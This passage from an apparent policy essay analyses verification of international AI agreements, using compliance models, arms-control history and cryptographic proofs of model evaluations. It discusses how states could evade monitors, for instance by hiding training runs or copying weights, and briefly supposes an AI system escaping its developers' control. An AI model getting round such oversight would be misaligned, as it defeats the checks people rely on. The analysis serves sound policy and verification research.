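The compliance condition can also include doubt about whether the injured state will respond. If that state responds to only half of the violations it detects, the expected loss from cheating halves. With *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 50%. If it responds to fewer than a quarter, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating. The US-based National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, better sensors alone would do little to make cheating less attractive.

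A threatened response to cheating may also be too dangerous to carry out. In Gan's basic example, a country that catches its rival cheating prefers to restart, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the scenario on which the simulation is based, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join it in a race. The follower knows this, so it doesn't believe the threat to restart, and monitoring cannot deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At the basic monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

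This result is awkward for anyone who thinks the danger of AI will itself lead states to agree, because that danger also weakens their main threat against cheating. But it depends on Gan's assumption that a country whose rival cheats can only restart development or wait. Sanctions or other political measures would punish cheating without adding to the risk of catastrophe, if governments were willing to impose them.

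### False alarms and partial inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss a violation but never accuse an honest state, and Gan likewise assumes that every finding is true. Real monitors make both kinds of mistake. In the early 1960s, for instance, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake.

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose that 5% of parties cheat, and that a check catches 80% of cheaters but wrongly flags 10% of honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, it would flag 40 of the 50 cheaters and 95 of the 950 honest parties. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, would be correct. A state that punished every flagged party would punish more than twice as many honest parties as cheaters.

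A second check makes accusations more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it again flags 32 of the 40 cheats and 9 or 10 of the 95 honest parties, so about 77% of the remaining accusations are correct. But requiring both checks to agree catches only 64% of all cheats, and the second check takes time that the injured side may not have.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If honest parties suffer the loss *L* with probability *f*, complying is better than cheating only if *g* < (*p* − *f*) × *L*. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 40, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the required chance of detection from 25% to 35%. Coe and Vaynman accept that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, but they expect a modest rate to leave their main results intact.

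Inspectors often cannot visit everywhere, so they visit a sample. Suppose that 5 of 100 sites hide a violation and inspectors choose 20 at random. They find nothing only if all five guilty sites are among the 80 they skip. The chance of that is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

so they find at least one violation about 68% of the time. To reach 95%, they would have to visit 45 sites. The calculation favours the inspectors in several ways. If they recognise a violation on only 80% of their visits to a guilty site, the 68% falls to about 59%. If the cheat puts everything in one site, the chance of finding it is just 20%. Three yearly rounds with fresh samples would raise 68% to about 97%, provided that the cheat did not move anything, but by then it might have won. And however many sites the inspectors visit, they will learn nothing about a 101st that is missing from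 their list.

### What a check is for

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the purposes of verifying frontier AI are to detect violations, deter them, and let parties show that they have complied. The same inspection can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. For example, a 68% chance of discovery is far more than is needed to deter a cheat who has 10 to gain and 40 to lose. But a government that wants to know whether a violation has occurred may worry that inspectors would miss nearly one in three violations.

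Inspections can benefit honest parties. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be complying or to be hiding violations at 5 of its 100 sites. If inspectors visit 20 sites at random and find nothing, the government should lower its estimate of cheating from 50% to about 24%. That may be enough to stop it from restarting its own programme, which gives an honest rival a good reason to want inspections. Harack and colleagues describe cooperative verification as a two-way process in which the verifier tries to find out whether the prover is complying, and the prover looks for a way to demonstrate it that is politically acceptable at home.

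### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman prove that in their model, when monitoring gives neither side a military advantage, some level of it will always support an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. The monitoring never has to be perfect, because the inspected state does better under the agreement than without one. They conclude that the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because an honest state could dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors if inspections did it no harm.

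"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that the main reason is that inspections reveal too much. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating, but not so revealing that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires at least a 40% chance of detection. If the inspected state can safely accept enough monitoring to give a 60% chance, a deal is possible. If it becomes too exposed above 30%, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

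The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into weapons. The material comes from a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Building the weapon is a smaller job that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit far more places that hold other secrets. The trade-off also depends on the state. A country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, has less to lose from inspection than one where the army owns them.

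An honest state may refuse inspections that could help its enemies. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, obstructed inspectors because their visits could have helped the United States overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

AI has some features that make monitoring easy and others that make it dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect the prospects for arms control. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on their work to place AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to see and distinct from anything civilian, and biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer or a biological weapon. A big data centre is visible, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the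 military. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

Daley also warns that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer secrets from harmless-looking records, and a rival could store those records until it had better software. The inspected state therefore shares less. This leaves the other side less certain, so its politicians demand more access, which makes the inspected state more nervous. This cycle seems plausible, but Daley draws it from nuclear history, and there is no AI agreement yet to test it against.

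Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied. Both states would have to trust the third party to be impartial and to keep out spies. As a safeguard, Daley prefers to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this could work for AI computing against a hostile state.

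### What the models take for granted

Gan's model focuses on the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets that monitoring exposes. Coe and Vaynman focus on those secrets and treat the money as negligible, which it usually is next to the cost of arming. An AI agreement could require expensive monitoring that also exposes secrets, so either model alone may be too optimistic.

Both models also treat a state as a single decision-maker that knows what it and its rival stand to gain. Nobody has measured *g* or *L* for an AI agreement, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The models can show which changes make an agreement easier or harder, but not whether a 32% chance of detection is enough. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that this is a political decision. Scientists can establish what instruments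 will detect and how often they will give false alarms, but opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee an agreement. The countries Gan describes may still race when monitoring is good enough to support a pause, because each will race if it expects the other to. Daley stresses that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. A leader that expects its advantage to become permanent may not want even an agreement that is easy to check. A state might also comply fully with a limit on compute and still use better algorithms to build the kind of system the limit was supposed to prevent.

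### When rivals could manage without inspectors

ITU calls verification essential without saying for which agreements. The same theory predicts that some will hold with no formal provision for checking.

In some cases a state gains very little by cheating. If *g* is 1 and *L* is 40, a 2.5% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, and leaks or defectors might provide that. In Coe and Vaynman's version, a state has no reason to arm secretly, even when nobody is watching, if the cost exceeds the expected benefit. Practice partly fits this. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, reports that arms control oversight often becomes stronger as weapons become more dangerous, though the pattern is only partial, and that agreements on lower-risk weapons mostly rely on lighter measures.

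In other cases cheating is easy to see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that parents need no special tools to check whether a child is brushing its teeth. Harack and colleagues make the same point about a state that promises to publish a model or transfer money. Where a violation is large and slow, such as building more battleships than treaties allowed between the world wars, each side can rely on its own spies and, today, on satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. States can then verify without each other's help and avoid the risks of letting inspectors in. This might work for a promise not to build a very large data centre, but not for a promise about what runs inside one, which Harack and colleagues note that other states cannot reliably see from outside.

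States may also hold back for their own reasons. Suppose that in Gan's example a country that advanced alone faced the same 40% chance of catastrophe as in a race, instead of 20%. Its payoff would fall from 3.2 to 2.2, below the 2.5 it gets from a joint pause. It would then have no reason to cheat on a pausing rival, even if it were certain not to be caught. But it would still prefer racing to being left behind, so with these numbers it would pause only if it were more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too.

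States could have that confidence without inspection. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that states which already expect their interests to align can restrain themselves informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. If political upheaval makes one of them less sure of the other, it may want a formal agreement with light information sharing. If states had expected each other to cheat, upheaval may persuade them that a deal is worth the risk, but only with much heavier monitoring.

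Verification is nearly essential for a pause in frontier training between rivals who each think that a secret lead would be valuable and that the other could hide the work, but it is less necessary for AI agreements in general. Whether rivals think this way depends on their beliefs about the technology. A government that sees a more capable AI system as a valuable advantage has to worry that its rival will cheat. One that expects such a system to escape its control has much less reason to build it in secret, but it still has to find out whether its rival shares that expectation.

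## What arms control agreements show about verification

States have been signing agreements to limit each other's forces since at least 1713. Vaynman counts about 225 of them, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some allow foreign inspectors into missile bases, while others rely on little more than the parties' word. Their record is the closest thing to a test of whether an AI agreement would fail without verification.

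The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that signatories who cannot verify each other's compliance have an incentive to assume the worst and cheat in turn. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from five case studies. The Center for Humane Technology, a US campaign group, goes further and largely credits technology for nuclear non-proliferation, arguing that rivals could not trust each other's promises until someone had built the tools to check them.

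### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Because an underground test could look like an earthquake, the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

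Neither three nor seven came from a seismologist, and Daley treats both as political judgments. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, that 5 of them were really tests, and that inspectors chose tremors at random and never misjudged a site. Three inspections would catch at least one test about 28% of the time, and seven would do so about 55% of the time. Either chance would be high enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, but too low for a government that wanted to be sure.

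Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a secret test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but its usefulness depended on the local geology, how hard the cavity was to build, and what other traces the explosion would leave. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to the cheating state and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

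The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the one category that would have required inspectors. States monitored compliance from a distance with their own sensors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear violation, though the evidence about one possible test in 1979 is mixed. Coe and Vaynman find that across the Cold War, the superpowers likewise mostly limited the weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

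The dispute over numbers made a complete ban harder to reach, but a compromise at five might not have produced one, since other disagreements remained. Better instruments haven't brought a complete ban into force either. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for a monitoring system, and the resulting network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the network serves, cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and eight of them had not done so when Baker wrote.

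### A ban without inspectors

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they set up no inspectorate. They share some information voluntarily, and a state that suspects another can ask for consultations. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

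Wasil and colleagues say this shows how a lack of verification undermined the convention. The case shows that a major power may sign a ban and break it when nobody has the right to inspect. But inspectors might still have missed the programme, because much of the equipment for making biological weapons also makes vaccines. Attempts to add an inspection system failed, partly because the United States feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets. According to Daley, governments also argued over biodefence and export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) reports that the US State Department was still raising concerns about Russian compliance.

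The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. They make routine visits, and a member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, which can begin at 12 hours' notice and which the accused state is not allowed to refuse. Syria used chemical weapons while a member, and the other members suspended some of its rights. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that this did not lead to widespread violations by other members. Inspectors can help establish that a government has broken its promise, but they cannot stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences.

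### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A few years later, START I limited long-range nuclear weapons, and New START did the same from 2011. Under all three treaties, each side declared where its missiles were and kept the list up to date. Inspectors from the other side visited a yearly quota of 10 to 28 declared sites, where they mostly counted and measured what they found.

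A detailed declaration is useful even if it is false, because a state that lies has to make specific claims that can be checked. If Moscow had declared only its total number of missiles, Washington would have needed information about many bases to disprove the figure. Once Moscow had declared a number for every base, a visit to one base could show that the declaration was false.

Inspectors went only to declared sites, so each government relied on its national technical means to look for anything hidden. Governments used satellites to search for secret bases and count missiles, and radar to track test flights. The treaties made this easier by barring the parties from jamming satellites or putting nets over mobile missiles, and the parties sometimes opened roofs so that satellites could see inside. Satellites still could not show some facts, such as the number of warheads on a missile, which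 New START's inspectors counted on site.

The most intrusive arrangement was at a few missile assembly plants under the INF Treaty and START I. Thirty monitors from the other side lived and worked near each plant. They could not go in, but they watched the fence and examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. New START's negotiators dropped the practice because it was expensive and had reportedly not been very useful.

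Little of this depended on new inventions, since inspectors had tools such as tape measures long before 1987. The Soviet leadership had spent decades rejecting inspections as espionage, but in the mid-1980s it reassessed how much secrecy it needed. Egel and Vaynman attribute part of the change in its negotiating position to this reassessment. Washington also had doubts. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers brought him a list of unresolved points, and Vaynman reports that the level of verification was at the top. The Center for Humane Technology's account is more accurate for the agreements of the 1970s, which depended on satellites.

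The three treaties have a good record. Baker found only one allegation of a secret and serious violation. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially national technical means, was adequate. Neither side is widely thought to have tried the worst violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than it was allowed. The checks may have deterred them, or neither government may have wanted to.

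### Declared and undeclared sites in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets countries without nuclear weapons use nuclear energy if they promise not to build a bomb. They declare their nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. For the most sensitive material, the agency designs these checks to have a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these safeguards.

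Iraq left its declared material largely alone and built a secret programme, some of it in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. It came close to making a bomb. Outsiders discovered the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities that the safeguards of the time failed to reveal. In effect, the agency monitored declared sites so well that countries that wanted to cheat built undeclared ones.

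Negotiators had left this gap knowingly. According to the accounts Baker collected, they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and doubted that most countries could build everything a bomb programme needs. They also thought governments would never accept searches of undeclared places, and that the IAEA had no good way to find them.

After 1991 the agency began to use powers it had neglected, and negotiated a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it reports on more activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The state also lets inspectors take environmental samples at almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, which can pick up particles of undeclared nuclear material. They found unexplained uranium at three sites in Iran this way.

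The protocol is a clear improvement, but it has rarely been tested. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol was in force there. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and it is slow to rule out secret work. For 2021, it reported that its evaluations remained open for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement. Many states haven't adopted the protocol, because each must consent separately.

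Within 12 years, inspections in Iraq showed that inspectors can miss a real weapons programme and can also fail to clear a country that has stopped its programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that the later inspections never reassured other governments because Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after ending its programmes, and that this contributed to the 2003 war.

### Agreements with little or no checking

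The first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences, the SALT I agreements of 1972, authorised no inspections. Each side verified the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Soviet Union broke one of these agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. It also violated a later agreement, SALT II, by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Many Americans wanted to withdraw and settle these violations before signing anything else, but both agreements survived, and the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while the disputes were still open.

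The Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which the United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed warheads, had no verification measures of its own. US intelligence agencies did not expect to be able to verify Russian compliance with confidence once START I expired, but thought Russia would probably comply because a large arsenal was expensive. In the compliance model's terms, Russia had little to gain from cheating. The treaty is weak evidence that unverified promises work, because START I inspections continued for much of the period and the warhead limit formally applied for only one day.

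A clearer case is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspection system, but according to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, it has worked remarkably well so far. CNAS contrasts it with attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, which had no lasting success. Those failures had little to do with detection, since the bombing of a city was obvious without inspectors. Governments broke the limits because they wanted to win a war and expected the other side to break them too.

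### Verified treaties that ended anyway

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for strength of verification. They considered the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors got, who the inspectors were, whether inspections were automatic, provisions on national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks covered. The four highest-scoring agreements no longer operate as designed.

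| Agreement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired, and New START later took its place |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 with no successor |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Collapsed in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The US withdrew in 2018, and Iran then reduced its compliance |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Still in force, despite the Soviet violation |

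The table is evidence against the idea that good verification will keep an agreement in force. It does not show that verification causes treaties to fail, because the scores measure what an agreement provides for, and the bitter rivals who have the most reason to demand strong provisions also have the most reasons to quarrel.

The Iran deal is the hardest to reconcile with that idea. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew anyway, objecting that the deal didn't restrict the nuclear programme enough and didn't cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Some critics also said that Iran could still cheat in secret. Better monitoring might have addressed the concern about cheating, but not the other objections.

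New START failed in a different way. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but each had lost much of its ability to confirm that the other was doing so. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to an extension. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the wider decline of nuclear arms control on new technologies, rivalries among more than two powers, and domestic politics that punish compromise.

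### How much a few cases can prove

These cases only partly support the common view. Agreements with no right to inspect sometimes failed badly, as the Biological Weapons Convention did, when a state could gain a lot from cheating and could hide it. Rivals managed with much less inspection when they could see violations themselves or had little use for the weapon. There is no example in this history of inspectors making unwilling governments willing to cooperate.

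Arms control treaties are a small and unrepresentative sample. States choose which agreements to sign, and they tend to avoid promises they expect to break. The agreements that were hardest to verify may never have reached a vote, so the surviving treaties may make verification look more successful than it would be across all proposed agreements. It is also hard to know whether states that complied did so because of inspections.

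Baker reports that the strongest verification system in each of the three main groups of nuclear treaties has no known major failure, but also that each faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. With so few attempts, a weak system could have a clean record by luck. One that caught only 37% of attempts would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. A clean record also assumes that no cheating went undetected. Baker thinks that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret, because a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about it. A developer or government with a secret AI system might prefer to use it without revealing that it exists.

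### Advice from the nuclear world

Daley expects governments to have the quarrel of 1963 again, this time over AI. They will have to decide the size of secret training run that monitors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Some objections will reveal real defects, and others will be "killer amendments", demands that look like engineering requirements but serve to prevent a deal. Daley proposes that experts test such objections in advance, with open funding, independent replication and agreed assumptions about a cheater's abilities, and publish their conclusions without revealing how to evade detection. He concedes that politics would still influence the decision.

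Panda and McKeon (2026), two nuclear specialists, agree in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. They complain that people who work on AI often confuse the IAEA's job, which is to check inside a country that civilian work is civilian, with that of arms control inspectors, who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement between states. They also warn against worst-case thinking. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to stop worrying about the worst scenarios. American planners, for example, never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. If a monitoring system had to rule out every such scenario, it would never be good enough, and its designers would probably demand access that no rival could grant.

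This advice is sound within limits, but the negotiators who wrote the early nuclear safeguards made the opposite mistake. They assumed that secret plants would be rare and that someone else would find them. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system and giving it the authority to close gaps quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards, for example, once covered only research reactors. The Additional Protocol has spread slowly, which suggests that the first agreement should include the authority to close gaps, before a scandal makes it necessary. Panda and McKeon likewise want the technical work to start now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Daley warns that AI experts do not have the two decades that the test-ban scientists had.

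### Missiles, plutonium and model weights

AI resembles nuclear technology in some respects that matter for verification and differs in others.

| | Missiles | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Missiles, launchers, warheads | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and their use, but not what a model can do |
| Copying | A factory has to build each one | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone holding the weights can copy them like any other file |
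| Civilian use | Very little | Nuclear power | Most kinds of office and research work |
| Speed of change | New types take years | Slow, though enrichment has become faster | New models arrive within months |
| Typical owner | Armed forces | States and energy companies | Private companies |

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium and largely ignore bomb designs. Both materials are fairly rare and give off radiation, and obtaining them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker sees specialised chips as the best equivalent for AI, since algorithms and data are harder to track. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Critics want a lower figure, but the amount actually needed hardly changes from year to year. Chips are an imperfect match because nobody can give a similarly stable figure for them. Better algorithms keep reducing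 the computing that a given ability requires, and Daley adds that a model can also gain new abilities by computing for longer before it answers, without any new training run.

Late detection is much more harmful with AI models than with nuclear material, because models can be copied. The IAEA sets the interval between inspections at one, three or twelve months for most material, to catch a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. A state that has stolen eight kilograms of material cannot make more by copying it. But a developer that has finished a forbidden training run can copy the weights to computers in several countries the same day, and inspectors who arrive a week later cannot know that they have found every copy. Daley therefore wants monitoring to work while training is under way.

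The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls the comparison with weapons a "category error". It describes arms control as counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to treating AI models like missiles, but a weaker one to the comparison with nuclear power, where inspectors check that civilian material stays in civilian use and don't cap the industry. Much also depends on what a rule restricts. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes agreements that block access to a technology, ban a weapon, limit its numbers or regulate its use. CNAS considers a ban on all military AI infeasible because the technology is widely available, but sees potential in rules for particular uses.

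Treaties have also dealt with technologies that changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. New START's limits made sense for 15 years. Even in the nuclear case, critics say that modern enrichment has become too fast for the IAEA's inspection intervals. An AI agreement that fixed a compute threshold for 15 years would soon cover the wrong systems.

Arms control inspections already extend to privately owned facilities. The IAEA inspects commercial nuclear plants, whose owners worried about industrial espionage. States with nuclear weapons volunteered some of their own commercial plants for inspection to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The larger difference is that companies, rather than governments, lead AI development. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that AI laboratories can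 alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. A government today may have to ask a company what it has trained, whereas the Soviet government in 1987 knew how many missiles it had because it owned them. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task. A state must be able to check its own companies before it can credibly assure a rival that nobody on its territory is training a forbidden model.

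## Technical proofs that a test or training run took place

The simplest way to check a company's claim about a model would be to take a copy of the weights and repeat the test. Developers rarely allow this, because anyone with the weights can run the model without its external safeguards or pass it to a rival. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions from the developer, which may train its next model on them and make later scores less meaningful. To address both problems, researchers have been working on ways for the computer that performs a test or training run to also produce evidence that outsiders can check.

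These proofs show what a computer did. They can establish, for example, that a particular model scored 15% on particular questions, but not that the questions were good, that the testers got the model to perform as well as it could, or that the developer has no other model.

### Commitments, proofs and sealed chips

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that identifies it. If a developer alters even one of a model's billions of weights, the hash changes completely. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the weights, or find a second set of weights with the same hash. The developer can therefore publish the hash and keep the weights secret. This is called a hash commitment, because if the developer later presents a different model as the original, its hash will not match the published one.

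A verifier can't learn how a model behaves from a hash alone. The developer can add a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else, for example that the weights with this hash produce a particular answer to a particular question. The developer's software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of small equations, then combines them into a few large ones. A single false step in the calculation makes the large equations fail at almost every point the verifier might test. The verifier tests a few points that the developer could not choose, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation and doesn't require the weights.

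A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, gets a similar result through hardware. It is a sealed part of a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the hashes. An outsider checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. The outsider also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that no one can reuse an old one.

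A matching hash is reassuring only if someone has read the software it identifies, so the source code should be public and anyone who rebuilds it should get an identical file. Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves also require trust in companies. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. Their argument assumes the chip has no flaws, but researchers have found flaws in several generations of enclaves.

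### Proving a score on a secret model

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first general demonstration of a benchmark score that outsiders could verify without the weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages with the verifier. The paper's software converts a trained model into equations and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the model on a public test as usual, then proves for each question that the weights matching the published hash gave the recorded answer. Anyone can check the proofs and count the correct answers. If the developer wants to keep the answers private, perhaps because a rival could train a copycat model on them, it can instead publish only the total and prove that it counted correctly.

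The models were tiny by the standards of frontier AI.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

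The language model, nanoGPT, took much longer than the larger image generator because proving time depends on the number of operations a model performs, and nanoGPT performs about four times as many. Its proving key alone filled 219 gigabytes. A language model also needs a separate proof for each fragment of text it writes. Each proof took 2,781 seconds, so unless the developer made many in parallel, a test of 100 questions would take more than three days with one-fragment answers and about 21 months with 200-fragment answers.

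Other teams have since greatly reduced the computation required. zkLLM, another system from 2024, used methods designed for language models and handled models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion. *ZKTorch* (2025) covered a wider range of models, proving outputs from every model in a standard industry suite on a single server. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion weights. That is about 1.6 million times as many as nanoGPT, though Maverick uses only 16 billion of them for each fragment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

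*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to prove 4,096 fragments of text from a model with 32 billion weights. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text and cost about 6.4 cents per request. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't keep the weights hidden as FlashProve does. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

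For the hacking test described earlier, a proof of this kind would show that the published score is correct and belongs to the model with the published hash. It would only partly show that the test ran as described, because it covers the model's calculation, while the result of a capture-the-flag task also depends on how the practice computer responded. South and colleagues note that even proving that a program written by a model ran correctly, while keeping the program private, is much harder than proving that the model wrote it. An agent may also work through far more text than the 1,024 fragments that FlashProve handles at a time. Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge suit this method much better.

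A valid proof can also accompany a misleading report. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. A zero-knowledge proof of that score would have been valid, but readers would not have learned about the other 26 variants.

### A private test on a private model

The questions in South and colleagues' examples were public, so a developer could have trained its model on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Enclaves can keep both the questions and the weights secret.

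*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step procedure. First, if the model is too large for the enclave, the enclave can make a compressed copy and sign a statement linking the copy's hash to the original's. Second, the developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and test software. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. The attested result goes into a public log. Third, when a user sends the model a question, the model runs in another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash does not match the log. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the audit result.

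A prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It produced fewer than two tokens (fragments of text) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without the enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then more than doubled it.

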